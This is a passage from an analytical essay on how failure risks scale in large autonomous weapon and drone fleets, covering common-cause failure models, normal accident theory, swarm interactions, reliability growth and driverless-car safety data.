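Rausand and Lundteigen give an example in which three units are exposed to a shock about once every eleven years, and each unit has a 20% chance of failing in a shock. All three fail in 0.8% of shocks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and at least two fail in 10.4%. Under the beta-factor model, all three would fail in every shock.

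Under this model, if a shock hits 10,000 drones and each has a 20% chance of failing, about 2,000 will fail, and the number will almost always lie between 1,900 and 2,100. The model therefore makes it practically impossible for such a shock to disable half the fleet. Nuclear engineers faced a milder form of this problem. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the original model tended to underestimate failures of many units at once, so later versions added "lethal" shocks that disable every unit. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) credits the combined model to Atwood. In its simulation, the units that a shock disables fail one after another instead of simultaneously, which in a fleet might give people some time to react.

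To apply the combined model to the 10,000 drones, suppose that:

- independent faults give each drone an error rate of 0.0007;
- a partial shock comes once in 1,000 operations and makes each drone fail with a chance of 20%;
- a lethal shock comes once in 10,000 operations.

These sources contribute about seven, two and one expected failures, for the usual total of ten. Almost every operation has around seven failures, but one operation in 1,000 has about 2,000 failures, and one in 10,000 has 10,000.

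The correlation between pairs of weapons is not enough to tell these patterns apart. Lagos and Ávila compared several shock models, set so that any two units failed together equally often in every model. In a group of 30 units with a pairwise beta factor of 5%, the average number that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 across models. With a beta factor of 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15.

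The gap between the models widens as the group grows. For 10,000 units and a pairwise beta factor of 5%, their formulas give an average of 1.05 units lost per failure event under one model and 500 under another. In the first model, nearly every failure involves a single unit, but a rare shock disables all 10,000. In the second, units fail only through shocks, each of which disables about 500. An army that had studied its drones only in pairs could not tell which model described its fleet.

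### One uncertain error rate for the whole fleet

Weapons can also fail together without any sudden event, when conditions are bad for all of them. The drone described earlier has an average error rate of 0.1% but errs far more often in towns than in open country. If the whole fleet of 10,000 goes to the same kind of place each time, and to a town one time in ten, it makes about one error per operation in open country and about 91 in a town. Each drone fails or succeeds independently within an operation, but failures are correlated across operations because all the drones share an error rate that changes with the location.

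The correlation between failures here is only about 0.007, but it lowers the chance of at least one error in an operation to 67%, from 99.995% if failures were independent at the same average rate.

The beta-binomial model replaces the two possible rates with a continuous range. For each operation, it draws one error rate at random from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and every weapon then fails independently at that rate. Two parameters, a and b, set the shape of the distribution. The average error rate p is a/(a + b), and the failure correlation r is 1/(a + b + 1). The beta distribution is unrelated to Fleming's beta factor.

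The table compares three models for 10,000 weapons with an error rate of 0.001. Both correlated models have a failure correlation of 0.1.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.995% | 99.99% | 6% |
| Chance that a tenth or more fail | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 420 |
| Chance that half or more fail | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 270,000 |

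In the beta-binomial fleet, about 94% of operations have no failures, and the others have about 160 on average. This fleet is far more likely than the shared-cause fleet to lose a tenth of its weapons and far less likely to lose half. The two fleets have the same error rate and correlation, but which is more dangerous depends on how large a loss counts as a mass failure.

The shared failure rate can be uncertain for two reasons. It may vary between operations with the weather or terrain, so that some operations go well and others go badly. Or it may be a fixed property of the design that nobody knows yet. In that case operations will either all go well or all go badly, and the first few should show the army whether the weapon is reliable.

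### Why more weapons do not average out the risk

Insurers like having many customers because individual losses average out. A large fleet gets the same benefit only for failures that are independent of each other.

To see how much remains, score each weapon 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score, a measure of how widely it varies around its average, is p(1 − p). Each pair of weapons adds a covariance of rp(1 − p), which measures how far their scores move together. The total number of failures has N of the variance terms and N(N − 1) of the covariance terms. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fraction of the fleet that fails:

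p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

The term (1 − r)/N comes from chance variation among individual weapons and shrinks towards zero as the fleet grows. The term r doesn't contain N, so adding weapons can't reduce it. In the beta-binomial model, r represents variation in the error rate that all the weapons share.

The table gives the standard deviation of the failed fraction (the square root of the variance) for an error rate of 0.1%.

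| Weapons | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32% | 0.45% | 1.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 1.00% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.32% | 1.00% |

With a correlation of 0.1, increasing the fleet from 10,000 weapons to a million makes no visible difference to the spread in the failure rate. For a very large fleet with correlation r, that spread is the same as for 1/r independent weapons, so the failure rate of a million weapons with a correlation of 0.1 is only as predictable as that of ten independent ones. The spread in the number of failures grows with the fleet, from a standard deviation of 100 for 10,000 weapons to 10,000 for a million, compared with about 3 and 32 if the weapons failed independently.

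The formula holds for every model in this section, provided that all pairs of weapons have the same correlation. It does not predict how much of the fleet will fail on a bad day, because a standard deviation of 1% around an average of 0.1% can arise when the whole fleet fails rarely or when a tenth of it fails less rarely, as the comparison of the shared-cause and beta-binomial fleets showed.

Scharre's contrast between soldiers and machines can be read as a claim that the correlation r is much lower for people than for copies of one program. It is still above zero for people, because they train together and follow the same orders, so a large army doesn't average out all of its mistakes either. The claim seems very likely to be true, but Scharre doesn't give a measurement of r for either group.

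### Where the assumption of independence misleads

At a given error rate, assuming independence overstates the chance of any failure and understates the chance of a mass failure.

If the fleet's common error rate in an operation is x, the chance of no failures is (1 − x)^N. The graph of this chance against x curves upwards, so its average over good and bad conditions is at least as high as its value at the average rate. In the example of towns and open country, the average rate of 0.1% would give a 0.005% chance of an operation without errors. The true chance is 33%, because nine operations in ten have a much lower rate and a 37% chance of no errors. The graph of the chance that all N weapons fail, x^N, also curves upwards, so variation raises that chance too.

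Assuming that weapons fail independently can overstate or understate the chance of reaching a cut-off between one failure and all of them, depending on where the cut-off lies. If a fleet averages ten failures per operation, eleven or more occur in 42% of operations when failures are independent, but in only 0.1% when they all come from one shared cause. The assumption understates the chance of reaching cut-offs far above the average, such as a tenth or half of the fleet, which are the ones that matter for Scharre's argument.

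Whether correlated failures make a fleet more dangerous therefore depends on the kind of harm one fears. If any single error could draw another country into a war, as in Kallenborn's example, correlated failures are preferable because they leave most operations free of errors. Scharre is concerned with many weapons failing at once. The Patriot shootdowns were tragic but "did not change the course of the war", whereas a fleet that attacked its own side might. Anyone who thinks that 10,000 errors in one day are worse than ten errors on each of 1,000 days would underestimate the danger by assuming that failures are independent.

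### Can anyone estimate the shared causes?

A sceptic can accept this mathematics but say that it is useless without a value for c, β or r. Shared causes are rare, and a date fault, a bad map and a hacked update have little in common, so counting past cases may not help to predict future ones.

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from nuclear engineers, who have tried for decades to estimate how often components fail together. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that data are usually plentiful on the failures of single components but very scarce on joint failures, especially those of more than two components. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, shock models have a further difficulty because estimating how often shocks occur requires counting those that disabled nothing, which people rarely notice.

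Even good records can leave β uncertain. Suppose a plant with pairs of pumps has recorded 18 single failures and one double failure. By the formulas of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, β is 10% if the staff always tested both pumps together, but about 5% if they tested them in turn, because testing in turn gives about twice as many chances to discover a shared fault. Records often omit which method the staff used. Scharre is also sceptical of estimates for rare accidents, and recalls that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

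The usual reply is that nobody has to predict each cause. The beta factor (β) is the share of failures produced by all the shared causes that engineers have not modelled individually. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that estimates of β did not appear to vary much even between widely different types of component. A later method, the alpha-factor model, uses recorded events to estimate how often failures involve one unit, two units, three and so on. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh propose a version that accounts for the cause of each failure, which partly answers the objection that the causes are too different to pool.

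A stronger reply is that leaving out shared causes still amounts to an estimate of β, because it sets β to exactly zero, the least believable value for identical machines. A small mistake also matters most at zero. For the fleet of 10,000, raising β from 0 to 1% raises the chance of total failure from practically zero to 1 in 100,000, while raising it from 1% to 10% multiplies that chance by ten. Uncertainty about β by a factor of two, or even ten, therefore matters much less than the error of assuming independence.

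This reply gives a good reason to include shared causes, but it doesn't justify borrowing the nuclear figures. Those come mostly from small groups of pumps, valves and generators, which wear out at different times. Copies of a program don't wear out, and under the same conditions they tend to make the same mistake, so β for a drone fleet could be well above 10%. An enemy who discovers a flaw can also trigger it deliberately, in as many drones as possible and at the worst moment, and records of past accidents wouldn't show how likely that is.

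A long run without failures would not establish that the error rate is low. If each weapon had an error rate of 0.001 per use, and every error came from one shared cause that made the whole fleet fail at once, a fleet of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of completing 100 operations, or a million uses, without a failure. An analyst who saw that record and assumed the weapons fail independently would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below three in a million, when the true rate was more than 300 times that bound.

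## The view that interactions between weapons create new failures

A fleet can fail even when every weapon in it works as designed. Suppose twenty drones fly towards a target along separate corridors, and each is programmed to switch to the clearest corridor if it meets jamming. A drone that switches alone avoids the jamming. If all twenty meet jamming at once and switch to the same corridor, which has room for eight, some of them will collide. Testing the drones one at a time would not reveal this problem.

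Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this accidental steering. In the simplest version, each agent i shifts some quantity by αᵢ. The total shift helps up to a threshold a and does harm beyond it. Every αᵢ is smaller than a, so no agent can cause the failure alone, but their combined shift exceeds a. In the example, each αᵢ is one drone and a is eight.

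People who hold this view think a fleet can fail in ways that no single weapon can. They can also accept that rare errors add up and that identical weapons fail together.

### Perrow's two conditions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Interaction is complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be very rare.

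The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for a different system hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

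Several parts broke at Three Mile Island, though each fault was minor. The drones in the crowded corridor are a more extreme case because no part breaks.

John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) applied normal accident theory to weapons in a 2014 talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) argues that autonomous weapons would probably be complex and tightly coupled, or belong to larger systems that are. It also warns that backup systems can cause accidents because they add hidden interactions and encourage operators to take risks. Scharre interprets the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. He credits Borrie with the point that a weapon that stops obeying commands can do harm without attacking anyone, because its own side would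 have to avoid it as they would an accidentally laid minefield.

Swarms also face a dilemma that Perrow saw in organisations. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise it in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control does the reverse. A swarm with one controller stops if the controller fails. A swarm whose drones decide for themselves can keep working after losing some of them, but nobody can list all the combinations of decisions the drones might make.

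Not every fleet meets Perrow's conditions. Ten thousand single-use drones that never communicate and fly far apart are loosely coupled, however complicated each one is. Simulations suggest that the degree of coupling makes a large difference. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots collected resources while 20% to 60% of them developed faults. The swarms coped well unless too few working robots remained or some robots depended on a failed one. Some breakdowns helped by reducing traffic in narrow corridors.

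*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) simulated a swarm of 200 robots arranged in a hierarchy, where a faulty robot could mislead those below it. With a fault rate of 0.1 and no fault handling, almost every robot was too far out of position within 25 seconds. A method for detecting and containing faults nearly eliminated losses at that rate, but the swarm still lost about half its robots to a 20-second burst of faults at a rate of 0.35.

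### How many interactions a fleet can have

Each of N weapons can pair up with N − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

N(N − 1)/2

Ten weapons can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950 and 1,000 can form 499,500, so a fleet ten times as large has about a hundred times as many pairs. Interactions can also involve three weapons, and 1,000 weapons can form about 166 million groups of three.

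The figure of 499,500 is an upper limit on how many pairs can interact, and does not measure how often they fail. Most pairs never meet, because two drones at opposite ends of a front share neither airspace nor a radio channel. Most pairs that do meet cause each other no harm. If each weapon interacts with m others on average, the number of interacting pairs is Nm/2. When a fleet spreads out as it grows, m may stay the same, and the number of interacting pairs then grows no faster than the fleet.

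Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated drones that arrange themselves into a picture without a central planner. The average drone had 10 radio neighbours in a swarm of 20 and 37 in a swarm of 300, even though the larger swarm had more room. That works out at about 100 linked pairs out of a possible 190 in the small swarm, and 5,550 out of 44,850 in the large one. The larger swarm had 15 times as many drones and about 55 times as many links, but 236 times as many possible pairs.

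Counting pairs can badly understate the problem in a confined space. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (Shrestha, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of up to 137 robots, each six centimetres long, in a 0.64-square-metre arena. Each robot planned its own path and exchanged plans with its neighbours. The table shows how often robots touched as they all followed a moving light, averaged over ten runs.

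| Robots | Possible pairs | Contacts per run | Contacts per possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 420 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 37,000 | 7 |
| 137 | 9,316 | about 86,000 | 9 |

When the number of robots doubled from 50 to 100, the number of possible pairs quadrupled but contacts rose 87-fold, because robots that swerved to avoid one neighbour had less and less room to avoid the next.

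The task mattered as much as the number of robots. With the same software, 100 robots made about 37,000 contacts when they headed for the light, but only 350 when they circled it. In groups of ten, robots with no light to follow touched 25 times, even though they were the farthest apart, because they had no common direction and more often met head-on. The other groups of ten never touched. A fleet that converges on one target may therefore have far more trouble than an equally large fleet on patrol.

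These contacts were between small simulated robots, and neither Horaira nor Shrestha and colleagues measured unintended engagements. The results show how interactions can increase as a group grows, but they are not error rates for weapons.

### How an error spreads through a group

Weapons can also interact by exchanging information. Kallenborn warns that an error in one drone may spread across a swarm, and describes a separate danger, "emergent error", in which inaccurate reports from several drones combine into a collective mistake. For example, one drone might overestimate the speed of a refugee convoy while another mistakes luggage on a roof for a gun. Neither report alone would be enough for an attack, but together they might lead the swarm to misidentify the convoy as an armoured column.

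One safeguard is to require k drones to confirm a target before an attack. Suppose that each drone has a chance f of mistaking a certain bus for a missile launcher. If exactly k drones look at the bus and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is f^k. If f is 1% and k is three, that chance is one in a million.

Now suppose only one drone looks at the bus. It reports a launcher, two neighbours pass the report on, and the software counts three reports. All three come from one observation, so the chance of a wrongful attack is f, or one in 100, the same as it would be without the safeguard.

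The chance of a false report also depends on the size of the group. If n drones fly past the bus and any one of them can start a false report, the earlier formula for at least one failure applies, with f as the error rate and n as the exposure. The table compares the result with a group that needs three separate sightings, where the chance of a false report is one minus the combined chances of zero, one and two mistakes.

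| Drones that see the bus | Attack needs three separate sightings | One report can count three times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a million | 3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | more than 99.99% |

Even separate sightings give little protection in a large group if k stays at three, because at least three drones will make the mistake by chance. Requiring a majority would solve that problem if the drones' mistakes were independent, but it would not help where one report can be counted many times, since a false report can reach 51 drones as easily as three. Drones with the same recognition software would also tend to make the same mistake about the same bus, so the middle column understates the risk for them.

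Designers can reduce the danger by counting observers instead of messages. In Horaira's swarm, each drone announces which position in the picture it has taken. Other drones relay this claim with its original identity and time stamp, so repeating an old claim cannot make it look new. Claims also fade unless their owner renews them. When Horaira removed this fading in the hardest conditions, with half of all messages lost, the share of runs in which the swarm completed its picture fell from 78% to 24%, because a wrong claim could block a position permanently.

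Discarding old information quickly protects a swarm against stale reports but also makes it more vulnerable to jamming. When the radio range was very short and 80% of messages were lost, a rival method that never forgot a claim succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 77% for Horaira's usual settings.

Experiments with real robots are much smaller. *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) used groups of five to ten robots that pooled their observations to reach a decision. Message loss rose with group size, from 0% to 7.5%, and accuracy did not improve in proportion to the number of robots. These groups were too small to show what would happen with a thousand robots.

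### Interaction with an enemy's weapons

An army can test its own weapons together but not with the enemy's, because neither side will share its software. If both sides' drones patrolled a border, moved closer to inspect anything unfamiliar, and treated a close approach as an attack, they would start shooting at each other even though both kinds were working as designed.

Scharre's main comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to US regulators, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and the reactions of high-speed trading programs drove prices down further. Others dispute this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held the trader partly responsible for the conditions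 that led to the crash. Independent research points to several causes. On most accounts, automated trading at least made the crash worse, and it could do so without any program malfunctioning.

Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can stop both sides. UNIDIR lists a "flash war" among the possible failures of autonomous weapons.

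The comparison with trading programs has limits, because those programs can react to each other many times a second, whereas a drone may need half an hour to reach its target and can attack only once. The comparison probably fits automated air defences and missile batteries better than slow attack drones.

An enemy can also make rare errors common. Suppose a weapon always errs when it detects a certain pattern, which appears on one object in 1,000. The error rate is 0.1%, but it could approach 100% if an enemy discovers the pattern and displays it everywhere. Scharre's list of added dangers includes hacking, false signals, the exploitation of predictable behaviour, time pressure and incomplete information. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Soviet leaders could have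 asked Washington whether the attack was real, but they would have had little reason to believe the answer.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated attacks in which one drone received a false position and passed it on. Other drones, which had no faults themselves, then crashed as they tried to stay in formation. In one set of missions with five drones, a random search for conditions that would cause a crash succeeded in 8% of missions, and a guided search in 49%. Tests under random conditions could therefore make a swarm look much safer than it would be against a capable enemy.

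Larger swarms were easier to disrupt. Across 100 missions for each swarm size, an improved search found a way to cause a crash in 28% of missions with five drones, 42% with ten and 83% with fifteen. With a different control program, the figures were 61%, 87% and 97%. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to crowding, which leaves drones less room to avoid a collision.

Small differences in numbers can also decide battles between swarms. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacking and a defending swarm with different sizes, weapon ranges and rates of fire. They found sharp break points between success and failure that people often could not have predicted by intuition or simple calculation. Once they had simulated enough battles, however, they could describe the results with fairly simple formulas, so behaviour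 that surprises designers is sometimes predictable. But Clark and colleagues had written the rules for both swarms, which no army can do in a real battle.

### What "inevitable" predicts

The main objection to normal accident theory is that it gives no accident rate. Any accident with a chance above zero will happen eventually if exposure keeps growing. If accidents come once in ten years on average, a fleet in service for 30 years has a 95% chance of at least one. If they come once in 10,000 years, the chance is 0.3%. Both accidents are "inevitable", but only the first should worry an army much. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" because the accident may not happen within the system's lifetime.

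The claim is also hard to test, because an accident seems to confirm it, and its defenders can always dismiss a long safe record by saying that not enough time has passed. A theory compatible with any record cannot explain why some organisations have run complex and dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents.

Defenders can reply that the theory is most useful for comparing systems. If analysts rated fleets for complexity and coupling beforehand, the theory would predict more surprising accidents in the fleets that scored high on both, given the same exposure. Accident data could show that prediction to be wrong, but the public record on autonomous weapons is too sparse for such a comparison. Horaira's simulations allow a rough one.

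Horaira gave each drone a safety filter that was separate from the software that assigned positions. The filter kept the drone within its own patch of space, whatever the rest of the swarm was doing. All 720 test runs had collisions without the filter, and none did with it. Horaira also proved that drones cannot collide as long as each can find a permitted place to move to. The designer prevented almost all of the collisions without having to foresee every interaction, which counts against a strong reading of "inevitable".

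Most of the few remaining failures occurred where Perrow's theory would suggest. Across all of Horaira's experiments, drones overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 runs. Four of these involved swarms of 150 or 300 drones in traffic jams, where some drones had no permitted place to go. The rival method in which claims never expired had overlaps in 46 of 4,262 runs, a rate about 45 times as high, though the mix of conditions differed. Its outdated claims left many drones waiting in the same place, so a flaw in the swarm's record-keeping led to collisions.

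This supports the weaker version of the theory, which predicts where surprises will occur but not how many. It also suggests building in slack as a remedy. But the filter made Horaira's swarms 14% to 23% slower to form their picture, and an army at war might not accept that delay. UNIDIR expects commanders to weigh safety against military advantage, for instance by keeping radio silence to surprise the enemy even though an open link would let them shut down a weapon that had started to go wrong.

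## The view that failure rates can be managed as fleets grow

A fleet of 10,000 drones can fly as many hours in one week as ten drones would in 19 years. If all 10,000 run the same software, the sameness that worries Scharre also makes the fleet easier to repair, because engineers who find a fault can remove it from every drone with one update. An army has to retrain each soldier to correct a bad habit.

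Engineers and defence officials who are optimistic about large fleets can accept that new weapons make mistakes, share faults and sometimes interact badly. They argue that a well-run fleet's error rate should fall the more its owners use it.

### How reliability grows

In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted failures of aircraft accessories against testing time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and found that the points lay close to a straight line. Many engineers have since seen the same pattern in other equipment, according to NIST's *Duane plots*, a handbook page from the US standards agency. The line corresponds to the formula

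F = at^b

where F is the total number of failures so far, t is the total operating time of the whole fleet, and a is a constant that sets the scale. If b is 1, failures keep coming at the same rate. If b is below 1, they become rarer as engineers find and remove faults. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US Department of Defense uses such models, describes an extension to single-use weapons, for which t can be the number of uses.

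With b = 0.5, quadrupling the operating time doubles the number of failures (4^0.5 = 2), so the failure rate per use halves. The table is based on the assumption that Kallenborn's 0.1% is the average over a weapon's first 1,000 uses.

| Uses so far | Errors at a constant 0.1% | Errors with b = 0.5 | Average error rate with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% |
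| 16,000 | 16 | 4 | 0.025% |
| 64,000 | 64 | 8 | 0.0125% |

Over 39,000 uses, the improving fleet makes about six errors instead of 39. Its current error rate is half its average rate so far, because the formula multiplies that average by b, which is 0.5 here.

The curve flattens because common faults tend to appear first. A fault that causes an error once in 100 uses will probably appear within a few hundred, but one that causes an error once in a million may go undetected for years. In NIST's example of a 1,500-hour test, the first four failures came within 347 hours and the next four took another 1,152.

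NIST's rule of thumb is that b lies between 0.4 and 0.7 in virtually all programmes of testing and repair, which means that each doubling of operating time cuts the failure rate by 19% to 34%. The rate would have to halve to keep the total number of failures level, so the total still rises, but more slowly than Kallenborn's multiplication implies.

The number of failures per year depends on how fast the fleet expands. With b = 0.5, a fleet of constant size has as many failures in its first year as in the next three years combined. If total operating time doubles every year, failures rise by 41% a year rather than doubling.

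### How long the improvement lasts

In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Jones doubts that reliability keeps growing for as long as Duane's formula implies. Jones examined 14 sets of failure times, mostly from military handbooks. The failure rate fell in ten of them and ended at two to five times its initial level in the other four. Where the rate fell, it usually fell over the first six or so failures and then levelled off, at an average of 17% of its initial value. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because Jones based the initial rate in the largest data set on a single failure that happened to come very early.

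If the error rate levels off, Kallenborn's multiplication applies again from that point. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and soon settles at 17% of that. Over 39,000 uses the fleet makes about seven errors, compared with six under Duane's formula, so an army could hardly tell from those uses which forecast is right. Over 390,000 uses the fleet makes about 66 errors, compared with 20 under Duane's formula.

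The National Research Council's panel thought the models were reasonable for planning tests and tracking progress if engineers checked the assumptions. It did not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, which it expected to show that they cannot predict reliability beyond the very near future.

### What a fleet needs in order to improve

To manage failure rates, somebody has to notice each failure, report it in enough detail for engineers to find the cause, and get the repair into every weapon. Conditions also have to stay similar, because most reliability growth models assume that only the design changes between tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that is tested and repaired in the cold and then tested in the heat, where it may do worse even though it has fewer faults.

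Single-use drones meet these requirements poorly. The explosion usually destroys whatever the drone recorded, and if jamming has cut the radio link, its operators may never learn what it hit. Some evidence can survive in the wreckage, but the enemy may recover it, as happened in Zaporizhzhia. An army can preserve more evidence by having drones send video until impact or by sending a second drone to film the strike. Reusable drones and air-defence batteries are easier to learn from because their records can survive each use.

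In a simple extension of the model, engineers remove each fault the first time they see it cause an error, but they see only a fraction s of all errors. They learn as much from t uses as they would from st uses with complete records. With b = 0.5, the current error rate is 1/√s times what it would be with complete records. If an army can trace only one error in 100, its weapons err ten times as often, and after a million uses they are only as good as they would have been after 10,000 uses with complete records.

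On this model, poor records slow improvement but do not stop it. The main difficulty is probably that some errors are much easier to see than others. An army soon notices drones that crash on launch or hit its own troops, but it may never learn that one hit a civilian car far behind enemy lines. Engineers could therefore make the weapon steadily more reliable while its rate of wrongful attacks hardly changed.

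Even a known fault can go unrepaired. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that a timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

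The assumption of constant conditions also fails in war, because the enemy adapts. A drone that has learned to ignore the enemy's existing decoys may still attack new ones.

### Safety reviews and reliable organisations

American officials rely on a review process as well as experience. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes that process as it stood in 2017. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, was an autonomy analyst on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers.

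The organisation that wanted an autonomous weapon first had to identify what the weapon would do, decide whether the benefits justified the risks, and check the planned use against policy and law. Any munition that a service might use in joint operations then needed a joint weapons safety review of its storage, handling, transport and use. The organisation also had to set up a safety programme for the weapon's whole life, and authorised lawyers reviewed the purchase. Most of this came before full engineering development, while changes were still fairly cheap. If a weapon later missed a required safety threshold, officials could withdraw their approval or change the production plan.

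Hall calls the process "laudable", and it gives officials several chances to stop a dangerous weapon. Hall wants to make three performance requirements mandatory for autonomous weapons: protecting friendly personnel from hostile action, surviving attack, and exchanging data with other systems. But none of them limits unintended engagements, and Hall mentions no threshold that becomes stricter as the fleet grows. Hall also concedes that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how such systems will perform against an enemy who adapts.

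Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, which is another reason for optimism. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual military examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines. These organisations defer to people with expertise, study their failures closely, and shift authority between headquarters and the people on the spot as the situation requires. They are the best evidence against the claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

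The model suits the people who maintain, update and launch a fleet. It is harder to apply after launch because it depends on experienced people stepping in when something looks wrong, and nobody can step in when a drone chooses its target without a radio link. Ding adds that many of the military operations behind this research, such as non-combat flying, protected safety from competing goals. A commander under attack might put other goals ahead of safety.

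### Faults that begin in procurement

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that researchers who study how armies operate their weapons start their analysis too late in a weapon's life. Contractors develop much military software under the waterfall model, fixing the requirements first and then designing, building and testing in sequence. Users often first see the system near the end, when changing its basic design is too expensive.

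Ding's main example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had pushed for the display to show this rate when the contractor was developing Aegis in the 1970s. According to Jaffe, the Navy discussed the software specification with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours.

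Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, too, operators and pilots knew about most of the identification problems. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about which station was steering. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, an airlift of more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit, had developed its flight-planning tool in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

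These cases give the optimists some support. People had identified many of the faults beforehand and could have repaired them, so the accidents were not simply the unavoidable result of complexity. The cases also show how long an organisation can leave a known fault in place. The evidence that better development prevents accidents is much weaker, as Ding partly acknowledges, because it comes from one 17-day operation with planning software. The three cases were also chosen because they were accidents, so they can't show how often waterfall development leads to one.

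### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a better test because a growing fleet of them has a public record. Waymo is the largest source of such data, and by June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% rarer, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

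The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a separate research organisation, also found a large reduction in crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

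Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Both Kallenborn and the optimists could cite these results to support their views.

Reliability growth requires the rate to keep falling. The table compares the latest figures with two earlier updates, one at 170 million miles (Waymo) and one at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). All figures are cumulative and relative to human drivers.

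| Miles without a human driver | Reduction in serious-injury crashes | Reduction in crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% |

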